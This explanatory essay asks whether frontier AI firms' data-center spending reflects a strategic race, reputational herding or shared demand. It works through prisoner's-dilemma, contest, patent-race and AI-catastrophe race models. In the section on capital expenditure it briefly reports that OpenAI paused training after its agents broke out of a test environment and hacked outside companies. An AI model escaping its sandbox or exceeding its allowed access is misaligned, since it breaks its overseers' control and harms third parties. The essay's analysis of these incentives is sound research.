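# Is Frontier AI Competition a Strategic Race or Reputational Herding?

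## The competing firms and the explanations for their behavior

In frontier AI competition, a handful of companies compete to build and sell the most capable AI models. They also compete in investment, because training these models and running them for customers requires data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars. During 2026, many of the people running this competition said publicly that it was moving too fast. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a company presentation from the same month put OpenAI's planned spending on computing at $856 billion, up from $600 billion in February. On September 12, the leaders of four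 rival labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In the same quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent a record of at least $210 billion on long-lived assets, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*.

The employees who signed the July statement explained the mismatch by saying that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is the strategic-race explanation, and it may well be right. But executives might also be copying one another because being the only one to miss out would damage their reputations, or they might all be responding to the same customers.

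### The layers of the industry

Frontier labs train the most capable models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which Elon Musk heads. Hyperscalers are the companies that run computing at the largest scale, namely Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) followed 510 large US companies over ten years and found that the well-known surge in technology investment came from fewer than half a dozen of them. These firms are few enough that each can watch all the others individually.

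The hyperscalers in turn buy chips, mainly from Nvidia but also from AMD, a smaller rival. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, the TPU and the Trainium respectively. Shareholders and lenders pay for whatever the firms cannot fund from their earnings.

Google and Meta train frontier models and build the data centers that run them, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI computing, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). That tally takes contracts at face value and includes spending caps that the buyers may never reach. Oracle's share of the total, about $300 billion, comes entirely from OpenAI.

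Anthropic's case is the best documented, because the company published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also compete with it, own part of it and buy its models, as Forlini (2026) described in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first. It has begun arranging data centers through other partners to reduce its dependence on the three companies. It also rents from SpaceX, which runs a competing lab.

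Much of the lending comes from the same companies. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion and may provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to Anthropic and offers it credit to pay the rent.

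Because of these ties, the firms are not simply rivals. If Anthropic takes customers from Google's models, Google loses as a competitor but gains as Anthropic's cloud provider and shareholder. The ties also make it harder to distinguish a race from ordinary demand. Amazon can truthfully report that a customer has ordered the capacity it is building, but if that customer is a lab ordering out of fear of another lab, the order is itself part of a race.

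### Capital expenditure, guidance and the decision to train

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that a company will use for years, here mostly data centers, chips and networking equipment. The company pays up front, but accountants spread the cost over the asset's useful life. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of around six years, and the rest went to data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. A company that spent $50 billion in those proportions would deduct roughly $6 billion to $8 billion a year from its profits. An executive can therefore commit a very large sum before much of it reduces reported earnings.

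Capex also leaves out much of what firms commit to spend on rented capacity. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and it will start paying rent to use them in 2028 and 2029. For a lab that rents, the closest equivalent to capex is a long-term purchase commitment. Anthropic listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in a November amendment to its prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes Microsoft, Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, but either side can cancel the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. Anthropic has to decide how much to spend well before it knows how much it will sell, and Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes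 clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* the mismatch between its commitments and its customers' freedom to leave at any time.

Guidance is a company's public forecast of its own spending or results. Meta forecast 2026 capex of $115–135 billion in January, $130–145 billion in July and $135–145 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its figure from $175 billion to $170 billion between July and October, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries of capacity by other companies, so it doesn't show that Microsoft was reconsidering its spending. Because guidance is public, executives learn what their rivals intend to spend, usually within days of each other, and so do the investors who will later compare them.

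Deciding to spend is different from deciding to train or release a model. A lab can stop a training run quickly and can withhold a finished model, whereas a data center takes years to plan and pay for. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI paused training after its own agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into outside companies, and that Anthropic disclosed a model in April 2026 that it had not released. OpenAI kept expanding despite the pause. Less than a month after disclosing the break-in, it had leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

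Executives' statements about slowing down contradict their companies' spending less than they appear to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it, and explicitly not to mean halting training. A company could do that and still want more data centers to serve its existing customers. Rising capital spending is therefore weak evidence that an executive is insincere about slowing down, but it still needs an explanation because companies don't spend this much by default.

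### Three explanations of one decision

Suppose a company has just announced a $50 billion data center, and a rival's chief executive has to decide whether to order one too. The price is realistic, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about that much. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared his figure with the prices in actual contracts.

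In a **strategic race**, she builds because the rival's data center changes what her company will earn. With more computing, the rival can train a better model or serve more users, and some of her customers will leave. If she builds, she keeps them, or perhaps takes some of the rival's. She cares about her company's position, so her reasoning would be the same if nobody ever found out who had made the decision.

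**Reputational herding** means copying others' decisions, even against one's own information, because being wrong alone damages a reputation more than being wrong with others. Here the chief executive's planners have told her that the data center will probably lose money, but she orders it anyway. If both companies lose money, her directors will blame the market, but if she stays out and the rival succeeds, they will blame her. The order protects her reputation but will probably lose her shareholders money. She might also copy the rival because its planners seem to know something hers do not. Economists call that an informational cascade, and it doesn't involve concern for reputation.

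On the **common-demand explanation**, the executive would have ordered the data center even without hearing the rival's announcement, because both companies see the same customers, technology and prices and reach the same conclusion. Huang calculated that a gigawatt would bring in $40 billion a year, repaying its cost in 15 months, before running expenses. Cape Fear Advisors found that price only in contracts lasting three to six months. Five-year contracts pay between a quarter and just under half as much per year, or about $50 billion to $95 billion in total. At the top of that range, the data center looks like a sound investment even without a rival. At the bottom, revenue does not cover electricity and staff on top of the upfront cost, so an executive who builds anyway either expects higher prices later or has another motive.

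A firm can also have more than one motive for a single order. Demand might justify $30 billion of a $50 billion order, and fear of a rival might account for the rest.

### Best responses and two games

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A firm's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of actions in which every firm is playing a best response, so none gains by changing course on its own. The firms may not like the result. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei came close to saying that one firm's speed changes the others' best responses when he conceded that a lab's being ahead "also accelerates the field".

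The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, the chief executive and her rival each choose whether to build now or postpone. The first number in each cell is her payoff and the second is the rival's. The numbers are invented and combine profit with any safety gained by moving more slowly.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival postpones | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
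| **She postpones** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **She builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival postpones, she gets 4 by building and 3 by postponing. If the rival builds, she gets 1 by building and 0 by postponing. Building is her best response either way, and the rival reasons the same way, so both build and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by postponing. Trust does not help, because even if she were certain that the rival would postpone, she would still do better by building.

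The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. The only payoff that changes in the table is the gain from building while the other side holds back, which falls from 4 to 2. The lower number could be right if a lone leader bears more of the blame for an accident, or if the lead is worth little when the technology is unsafe to sell.

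| Stag hunt | Rival postpones | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She postpones** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **She builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now her best response is to do whatever the rival does. There are two equilibria, one in which both firms postpone and one in which both build. Doubt about each other can keep the firms in the second, although both prefer the first. If she puts the chance that the rival postpones at *p*, postponing is worth 3*p* to her on average and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so postponing is better only when *p* is above one half. With more rivals, she needs to be surer of each one. Suppose she has three, and one of them building is as bad for her as all three building. If they decide independently, she needs to be about 80% sure that each will postpone, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is just over one half.

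Axios describes the labs' situation as "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because any lab that slows alone risks defeat. Both tables include that risk, since slowing alone has a payoff of 0. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's prospectus as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does, though it would let in outside evaluators. This also fits both games, since even a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would sign an agreement enforced on everyone. The games differ in what a lab would do if its rivals had slowed and nothing obliged it to follow.

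Both tables describe a race so long as the payoffs are the company's. If the payoffs are instead the executive's own standing, herding looks much like the stag hunt, because she is safe building when others build and safe waiting when others wait. Under common demand, in its pure form, the rival's choice has no effect on her payoff, so there is no game. She builds whatever the rival does, as she would in the prisoner's dilemma, but without the dilemma's strong incentive to see the rival stopped.

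### Why the explanation matters

A measure that removes one motive for building data centers may not affect another. An enforced limit on how fast any lab may improve its models would reassure a chief executive who fears that a rival will pull ahead. It would do much less for one who fears looking foolish next to her peers, as long as those peers keep announcing data centers. Her board could ease that fear by no longer judging her against them, but a company in a real race would keep building. If labs are building to meet existing demand, neither measure would change much, and slowing construction would mean turning away paying customers.

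Companies make the decisions in question, but governments also compete over AI, and executives cite that rivalry as a limit on what they can agree to. Amodei argues that US labs can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. For the chief executive with the $50 billion decision, China is then another rival that might build while she waits, and no agreement among American companies would bind it.

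## The case that firms are in a strategic race

In January 2026, eight months before he called for pacing, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that his industry would find it hard to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it "nearly as fast". He imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that build on their products having combined revenue of about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion. He called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization struggles to restrain it at all. He expected the commercial race to intensify and distract companies from keeping their models under control, and he thought only legislation could solve this.

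The essay claims that one firm holding back achieves little if others carry on, and that the market may be enormous. These claims could both be true without a race, which also requires that a firm's earnings depend on its position relative to its rivals. Economists have modeled this kind of competition for decades, and their models show roughly how much a firm would spend and how it would react to its rivals.

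### A contest for a prize

In the simplest model, *n* equal firms compete for a prize worth *V*. Each firm spends money that it cannot get back, and its chance of winning is its share of everything spent. If one firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *R*, its expected profit is *V* × *x*/(*x* + *R*) − *x*. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by *R*/(*x* + *R*)², so the firm keeps spending until that gain, multiplied by *V*, is worth only a dollar. When all the firms do this, *R* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, and each firm spends

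*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

In an illustrative case, four firms compete for a prize of $3 trillion. (Amodei's $3 trillion is a year's revenue for several industries, not one winner's profit.) Each firm spends 3/16 of the prize, or about $0.56 trillion. Together they spend $2.25 trillion, three quarters of the prize. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth $0.75 trillion, so it expects a net gain of about $0.19 trillion.

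If all four firms halved their spending, each would save $0.28 trillion and still have a one-in-four chance of winning. But a firm that expected its rivals to halve their spending would do best to raise its own to about $0.75 trillion, which would lift its chance of winning to 47%. A firm that halved its spending alone would see its chance fall from 25% to 14% and would be about $40 billion worse off on average. A company can therefore truthfully say that it wants everyone to slow down but would be worse off if it slowed down first.

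The formula can also be used to calculate how large a prize a firm must expect to justify a given budget. Four equal firms would each spend $856 billion, the figure for computing in OpenAI's July plan, if the prize were about $4.6 trillion. OpenAI will use much of that computing to serve customers, so it will spend less than that on the contest. The bigger problem is that nobody observes *V*. Some value of *V* would justify almost any budget, so a match between the formula and actual spending isn't evidence of a race.

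A firm's winnings may also grow faster than its share of spending. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, models people who invest in their own skills when pay rises exponentially with skill, then applies the model to companies training chatbots. Because each improvement is worth more than the last, firms often invest as much as they can borrow, and most never earn it back. Kuhle cites the example of Google, which planned $185 billion of AI capital spending for 2026 after a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025.

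In the basic version of this model, though, a firm's return depends only on how good its own product is. The firm would borrow to the limit even if it had no rivals, which is closer to the common-demand explanation. A second version adds the race by making part of a firm's income depend on being better than average, as it would if a slightly better chatbot took most of the users. Firms then spend more than is good for them as a group. Both versions predict very high spending, so high spending alone cannot show which is right.

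### Who pays when the race gets crowded

Patent-race models add time to the contest. A firm's spending determines its chance of making a discovery in any given period, and the first firm to make it takes the whole prize. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays the full cost of its research program at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed the model so that each firm pays throughout the race and stops when one of them wins. That change reverses the effect of competition on each firm's effort.

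When firms pay up front, an extra rival makes it more likely that someone else will get there first, so each dollar is less likely to pay off and each firm spends less. The firms' combined effort still rises, so the discovery tends to come sooner. When firms pay as they go, a firm's gain from winning today is the prize minus the value of still being in the race tomorrow. An extra rival lowers the value of still being in the race, so winning today matters more and each firm tries harder.

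In an invented example to illustrate the size of the effect, the prize is again $3 trillion and firms discount future money at 10% a year. A firm that spends $250 billion, either once or every year, makes one discovery every four years on average, and quadrupling the spending doubles that rate.

| How firms pay | Spending per firm with two firms | Spending per firm with four firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
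| Up front (Loury) | $0.37 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| As the race runs (Lee and Wilde) | $0.30 trillion a year | $0.42 trillion a year |

Data centers look more like an up-front cost, because companies pay for them, or commit to renting them, before they know how the competition will turn out. Research looks more like a running cost, because a lab can move its researchers to other work once a rival has won. A well-funded new lab should therefore make existing labs a little more cautious about building data centers and more aggressive about using the computing they already have.

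Loury's model fits AI firms only roughly. A company that loses the AI race can still rent out its data center, while the loser in the model has nothing left to sell, so the fear of wasting money should discourage AI firms from building less than the model predicts. Hyperscalers also decide on new construction every few months, so over several years their capex behaves partly like a running cost. A rival's announcement could make the chief executive with the $50 billion decision more or less willing to spend, depending on how much of the money she could recover if she lost.

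### Leaders, challengers and laggards

In both patent-race models, a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending, so no firm is ever ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) lets firms accumulate experience. If the leader can see what the follower is doing and always has time to respond, the follower knows it will lose and drops out at once, even if it is only slightly behind. This pre-emption gives a firm a reason to start early and build a visible lead. The race continues only if the follower can leapfrog the leader, for example by making progress before the leader notices.

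*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which firms advance by uncertain steps. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together. A firm that falls far behind reduces its effort because it would have to win many steps in a row to catch up. By this reasoning, frontier labs should spend most intensely when their models are nearly equal. OpenAI's response to Google in December 2025 fits this prediction well. After Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on several benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" and moved resources from other planned products to improving ChatGPT. However, he might have done the same if he had simply found the comparison embarrassing.

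A challenger can also have more to gain than the leader. Suppose the leader earns $40 billion a year from its current model, a challenger earns $5 billion, and a much better model would earn whoever built it $100 billion. The leader would gain $60 billion a year, because the new model would replace its old one, while the challenger would gain $95 billion. The leader also stands to lose its $40 billion if the challenger succeeds. But Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that when the timing of a discovery is uncertain and the discovery is big enough to displace the old product, the leader still invests less than the challenger, because it keeps earning from the old product until somebody succeeds. Lerner (1997) found a similar pattern in the disk drive industry, where firms behind the leader were more likely to innovate.

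These models differ on which firm should spend most. Harris and Vickers expect it to be the leader, and Reinganum expects it to be the challenger. Either pattern in the AI industry would be consistent with some kind of race, which makes the explanation harder to refute. But in all of the models, a firm's spending should respond to its position. If a firm spent the same whether it was ahead, level or far behind, that would count against a race.

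### Racing toward a shared danger

Several of the people running AI companies think that their race, unlike a patent race, could end in catastrophe for everyone. It is not obvious why a selfish company would hurry toward that outcome. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) offered an early answer.

In their model, each team has an ability at building AI, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who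 wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level *s* of *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With *µ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams choose *s* = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. Halving enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

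Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own ability. A team that knows it is weak has to skip precautions to have any chance of winning, and a team that can see a close rival is under pressure to do the same. Frontier labs publish benchmark scores and can test one another's released models, so they are some way from the safest case, in which no team knows its own or its rivals' ability. But the model has one race, one winner and one way of speeding up, which is to skip precautions, so it can't show how much anyone should spend on data centers.

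*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a stronger argument for why danger might not slow anyone down, which is that each side would suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it. On this argument, the harm cancels out when a side compares racing with holding back, so the fear that a rival will get there first determines its choice. This is correct if a lab's own haste doesn't affect the total danger. If haste adds to the danger, some of the harm doesn't cancel out, and a lab has at least a selfish reason for caution.

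Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out will suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

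If the model is right, an executive can sincerely warn that AI might be disastrous and still spend billions building it, even if she isn't worried about her reputation. She only needs to believe that other firms will go ahead and that winning would be valuable if disaster didn't happen.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of neglecting shared danger. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Safety researchers learn more as time passes, so going slower usually makes the whole period less dangerous. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys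 the value of all three.

The key quantity is how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, where 1% is very nearly a 1% chance of catastrophe. Waiting has a cost even without rivals, because profits arrive later, and Gan sets that cost at 0.25% a month. If one rule slowed all labs together, they would accept a month's delay whenever it cut the hazard by at least 0.25%.

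A lab deciding alone gives up a full month of its profits by waiting, but its delay removes only its own third of the danger. It therefore wants a reduction three times as large, 0.75%, before it will wait. The other two labs would also be safer if it waited, but it doesn't count their gain. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

The contest adds much more. Arriving earlier than its rivals improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value. With *N* labs, discount rate *r*, prize share *π* and a contest sensitivity *κ*, which measures how strongly a head start improves the odds, a racing lab accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by

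*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

In the main case, *κ* is 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The contest term is 7.5%, and the total is about 8.3%. The next table shows Gan's results with each force switched on and off.

| What drives the labs apart from earlier profits | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
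| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (one rule for all labs) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, and labs under a common rule take 69. How much the contest contributes to the difference in danger depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it causes gives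 three times the weight to anything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, for an average of 44%. The hazard externality therefore accounts for more of the gap on average.

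Gan took the 18 months, the three companies and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and estimated none of this from the behavior of actual labs. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing on capability research and then chose *κ* so that they would, as the paper openly states. The 69 months is a result of the model, while the 18 months is an input. The calculation therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to make labs go that fast, given everything else in the model, but it cannot show that they are in one. If executives were hurrying because they feared for their reputations, the same procedure would attribute their hurry to the prize.

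The paper also finds that if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone push the labs past the assumed pace, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but the comparison is loose because the estimates concern AI in general, not a full-speed takeoff. Still, an executive who privately thinks the danger is that low might go just as fast with no prize for being first. The model also leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' payoffs, so it can't be used to estimate how much of their computing they would buy for ordinary commercial reasons.

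More labs make the race worse in the main version of Gan's model. Two labs would devote 11% of their computing to capability research, three would devote 50%, and four would reach the 95% limit. Each new lab brings its own computing, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among more firms, but the two papers reach a similar conclusion. But if each additional lab also adds its own danger, Gan finds that individual labs may slow down somewhat as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in every case he calculated.

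### Releasing early or letting a rival go first

Competition doesn't always make firms hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modeled two firms, each with a new AI system that may turn out to be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now, or test it privately and decide later. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market afterwards if its system is safe.

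Suppose private testing is perfect, and that releasing now would lose a lone firm $10 billion on average because of the risk of an accident. If both firms release now, they share the market and lose $5 billion each. Suppose also that releasing now instead of later is worth some amount *G* in later sales, whether it puts a firm ahead of its rival or prevents it from falling behind. If *G* is $12 billion, both release now whatever the other does, although both would do better if they waited. If *G* is $4 billion, both wait. (These numbers are invented, but they follow the conditions in the paper.)

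At $7 billion, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Releasing alone would cost a firm more than it gained, but if the rival is releasing anyway, the firm loses only $5 billion by releasing and protects $7 billion of sales. So both release or both wait, as in a stag hunt. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". People often use that phrase for herding, but here firms fear missing out on market share, so an executive who admits to this fear could be either racing or herding.

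The opposite problem appears when private testing is poor and the two systems are so similar that if one is unsafe, the other probably is too. Each firm would then like its rival to release first, so that it can learn from the result. Fewer firms release early than would maximize their combined profit. As the risk of an accident rises, firms go from rushing to waiting, and finally to not releasing at all, which is what they should do at that level of risk.

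This model covers only releases, which a company can reverse, but the incentive to wait should also apply to data centers, which it mostly cannot. If a rival's results would show whether the demand for computing is real, a cautious firm could let the rival build first and learn from its mistakes. Instead, the largest companies are building at the same time. If they are in a race, that would mean they expect to lose more by being late than they would gain from the information.

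### Is there a lasting prize?

All of these race models assume that a lead stays valuable for long enough to justify the effort of gaining it. The recent history of AI gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, and within months several other companies had reasoning models too, including some that anyone could download. The labs work from similar ideas, and they can raise similar amounts of money and buy similar equipment. Amodei's remark that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast is a reason for a company not to hold back, but it also implies that rivals would soon catch up with any company that pushed ahead.

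If leads are short-lived, firms could still be racing, but the race would explain less of their spending. Suppose each lead is worth $100 billion before rivals catch up. By the contest formula, four firms would each spend about $19 billion per lead, and each firm would need 30 such rounds to reach the $0.56 trillion of the earlier example. Gan's model is just as sensitive to the value of a lead. If a head start counted for half as much, the labs would devote 8% of their computing to capability research instead of 50%, and the takeoff period would last 29 months instead of 18.

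One reply is that scale will eventually reduce the number of competitors. Choi and colleagues note that the cost of a frontier model is rising so quickly that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer companies that make one. Firms would then be racing to be among the survivors. This reply fits spending on data centers particularly well, since that spending itself drives weaker firms out. If four companies are competing and only three can survive, each has to avoid coming last, but it doesn't much matter whether it comes first or third.

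Customers may also find it hard to leave. Once an AI agent has learned how a company works and the company has connected it to other software, replacing it is hard even if a rival's model is slightly better. Users' corrections and questions can also help a lab improve its model, which then attracts more users. Choi and colleagues give both as sources of first-mover advantage, though they also cite Hagiu and Wright (2025), who argue that this feedback is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops improving the model much. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so whatever keeps them has to come from the product rather than a contract, though switching may still be hard.

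*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) accepts that catching up is cheap but argues that the final breakthrough would still be a winner-take-all prize. On this view, easy imitation only makes the race more volatile, because today's leaders can't count on their resources to keep them ahead. The argument assumes that there will be a final breakthrough and that rivals will not match it as they have matched earlier ones. It is also hard to reconcile with the spending it is supposed to explain, because a company has less reason to pay $50 billion for more resources if superior resources don't secure a lead.

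The most important reply is that AI is speeding up AI research. A lab with a better internal model can use it to build the next one sooner. In January Amodei wrote that AI was already substantially accelerating Anthropic's progress, and that models might be one or two years from building their successors on their own. If so, a lead could grow instead of fading.

That conclusion needs one more step, because faster progress doesn't by itself lengthen a lead in months. If two labs follow the same path three months apart, and both speed up as their models improve, the follower still reaches each point three months after the leader. The lead grows only if the leader has something the follower can't copy or buy, such as a model it keeps for its own researchers. But as the labs speed up, more can happen in those three months. On the full-speed path in Gan's model, the first half of the progress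 takes about 15 months and the second half takes three, so a lab three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished.

Quick imitation over the past few years is therefore weak evidence about what a lead will be worth if research speeds up this much. An executive who expects this speedup can reasonably treat the coming race as different from earlier ones. She also can't wait to find out whether she is right, because on Amodei's timetable a firm might take the decisive lead before a data center ordered late is ready.

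## The case that executives are herding to protect their reputations

An executive who orders a data center before she knows whether her company needs it will later have to defend the decision to directors and shareholders who can see what her rivals did. Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He was describing a long-term investor who manages other people's money and answers to a committee, a board or a bank. Such an investor buys what others avoid, so he looks rash from the start. If he succeeds, his employers become surer that he is rash, and if he fails in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely, they show him little mercy.

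Keynes didn't explain why sensible employers would judge people this way, when someone who was right while everybody else was wrong would seem to be the person to hire. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) offers an explanation in which both managers and employers act rationally. Managers ignore good information of their own and copy each other because employers, reasoning correctly, would think less of them if they didn't.

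### Two managers and an audience

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide one after the other whether to make the same kind of investment. Neither knows whether he is an able manager. Before deciding, each gets a private signal, such as a forecast from the company's planners, which helps predict whether the investment will be profitable only if the manager is able. The second manager also sees the first one's decision. Potential employers later see both decisions and the result, and revise their opinion of each manager, which is all the managers care about.

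Able managers tend to make the same mistakes because they all read the same evidence well, and that evidence is sometimes misleading. Less able managers tend to make different mistakes from one another, so making the same mistake as a peer is weak evidence of ability.

In an invented example, the first manager runs a rival company that has announced a $50 billion data center, and the second is the chief executive who has to respond. Half of all managers are able, and demand for computing is equally likely to be strong or weak. An able manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and two able managers always get the same signal. Every other manager's signal is a coin flip. Suppose for now that observers infer a good signal when a manager builds and a bad one when a manager stays out.

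If demand turns out weak, anyone who built has failed. The table gives the chance of two kinds of failure for each of the four equally likely pairs of managers.

| Who is able | Both get a good signal and fail together | Only she gets a good signal and fails alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 20% | 0% |
| Only she | 10% | 10% |
| Only the rival | 10% | 40% |
| Neither | 25% | 25% |

When both managers fail, the percentages add up to 65, and she is able in 30 of those 65, so observers put the chance that she is able at 46%. When she fails alone, she is able in only 10 of 75, or 13%. Two able managers never disagree in this example, so a lone failure rules out the possibility that both are able.

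Now suppose the rival has built and her own signal is bad. As far as she knows, the two signals are equally reliable, so they cancel out and she puts the chance of strong demand at 50%. The next table shows the probability observers would assign to her being able.

| Her choice | Demand is strong | Demand is weak | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Build, like the rival** | 65% | 46% | 56% |
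| **Stay out** | 13% | 53% | 33% |

She copies the rival. If the data center would gain $10 billion in a strong market and lose $12 billion in a weak one, her decision costs her shareholders $1 billion on average. The rival's decision was sound, because a good signal on its own raises the chance of strong demand to 65%.

Observers would eventually realize that she would build whichever signal she received. They would then learn nothing about her from her decision to build, and their estimate would stay at 50% whatever happened. If she stayed out, they would infer a bad signal and lower the estimate to 33% on average, so copying is still her best choice.

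Herding protects only the follower's reputation. Observers know that the chief executive who moved first acted on his own signal, so they judge him by the result alone, and after a failure they put the chance that he is capable at 29%. Scharfstein and Stein's model therefore explains why a second company builds, but the first company needs another reason, such as a good forecast or a race.

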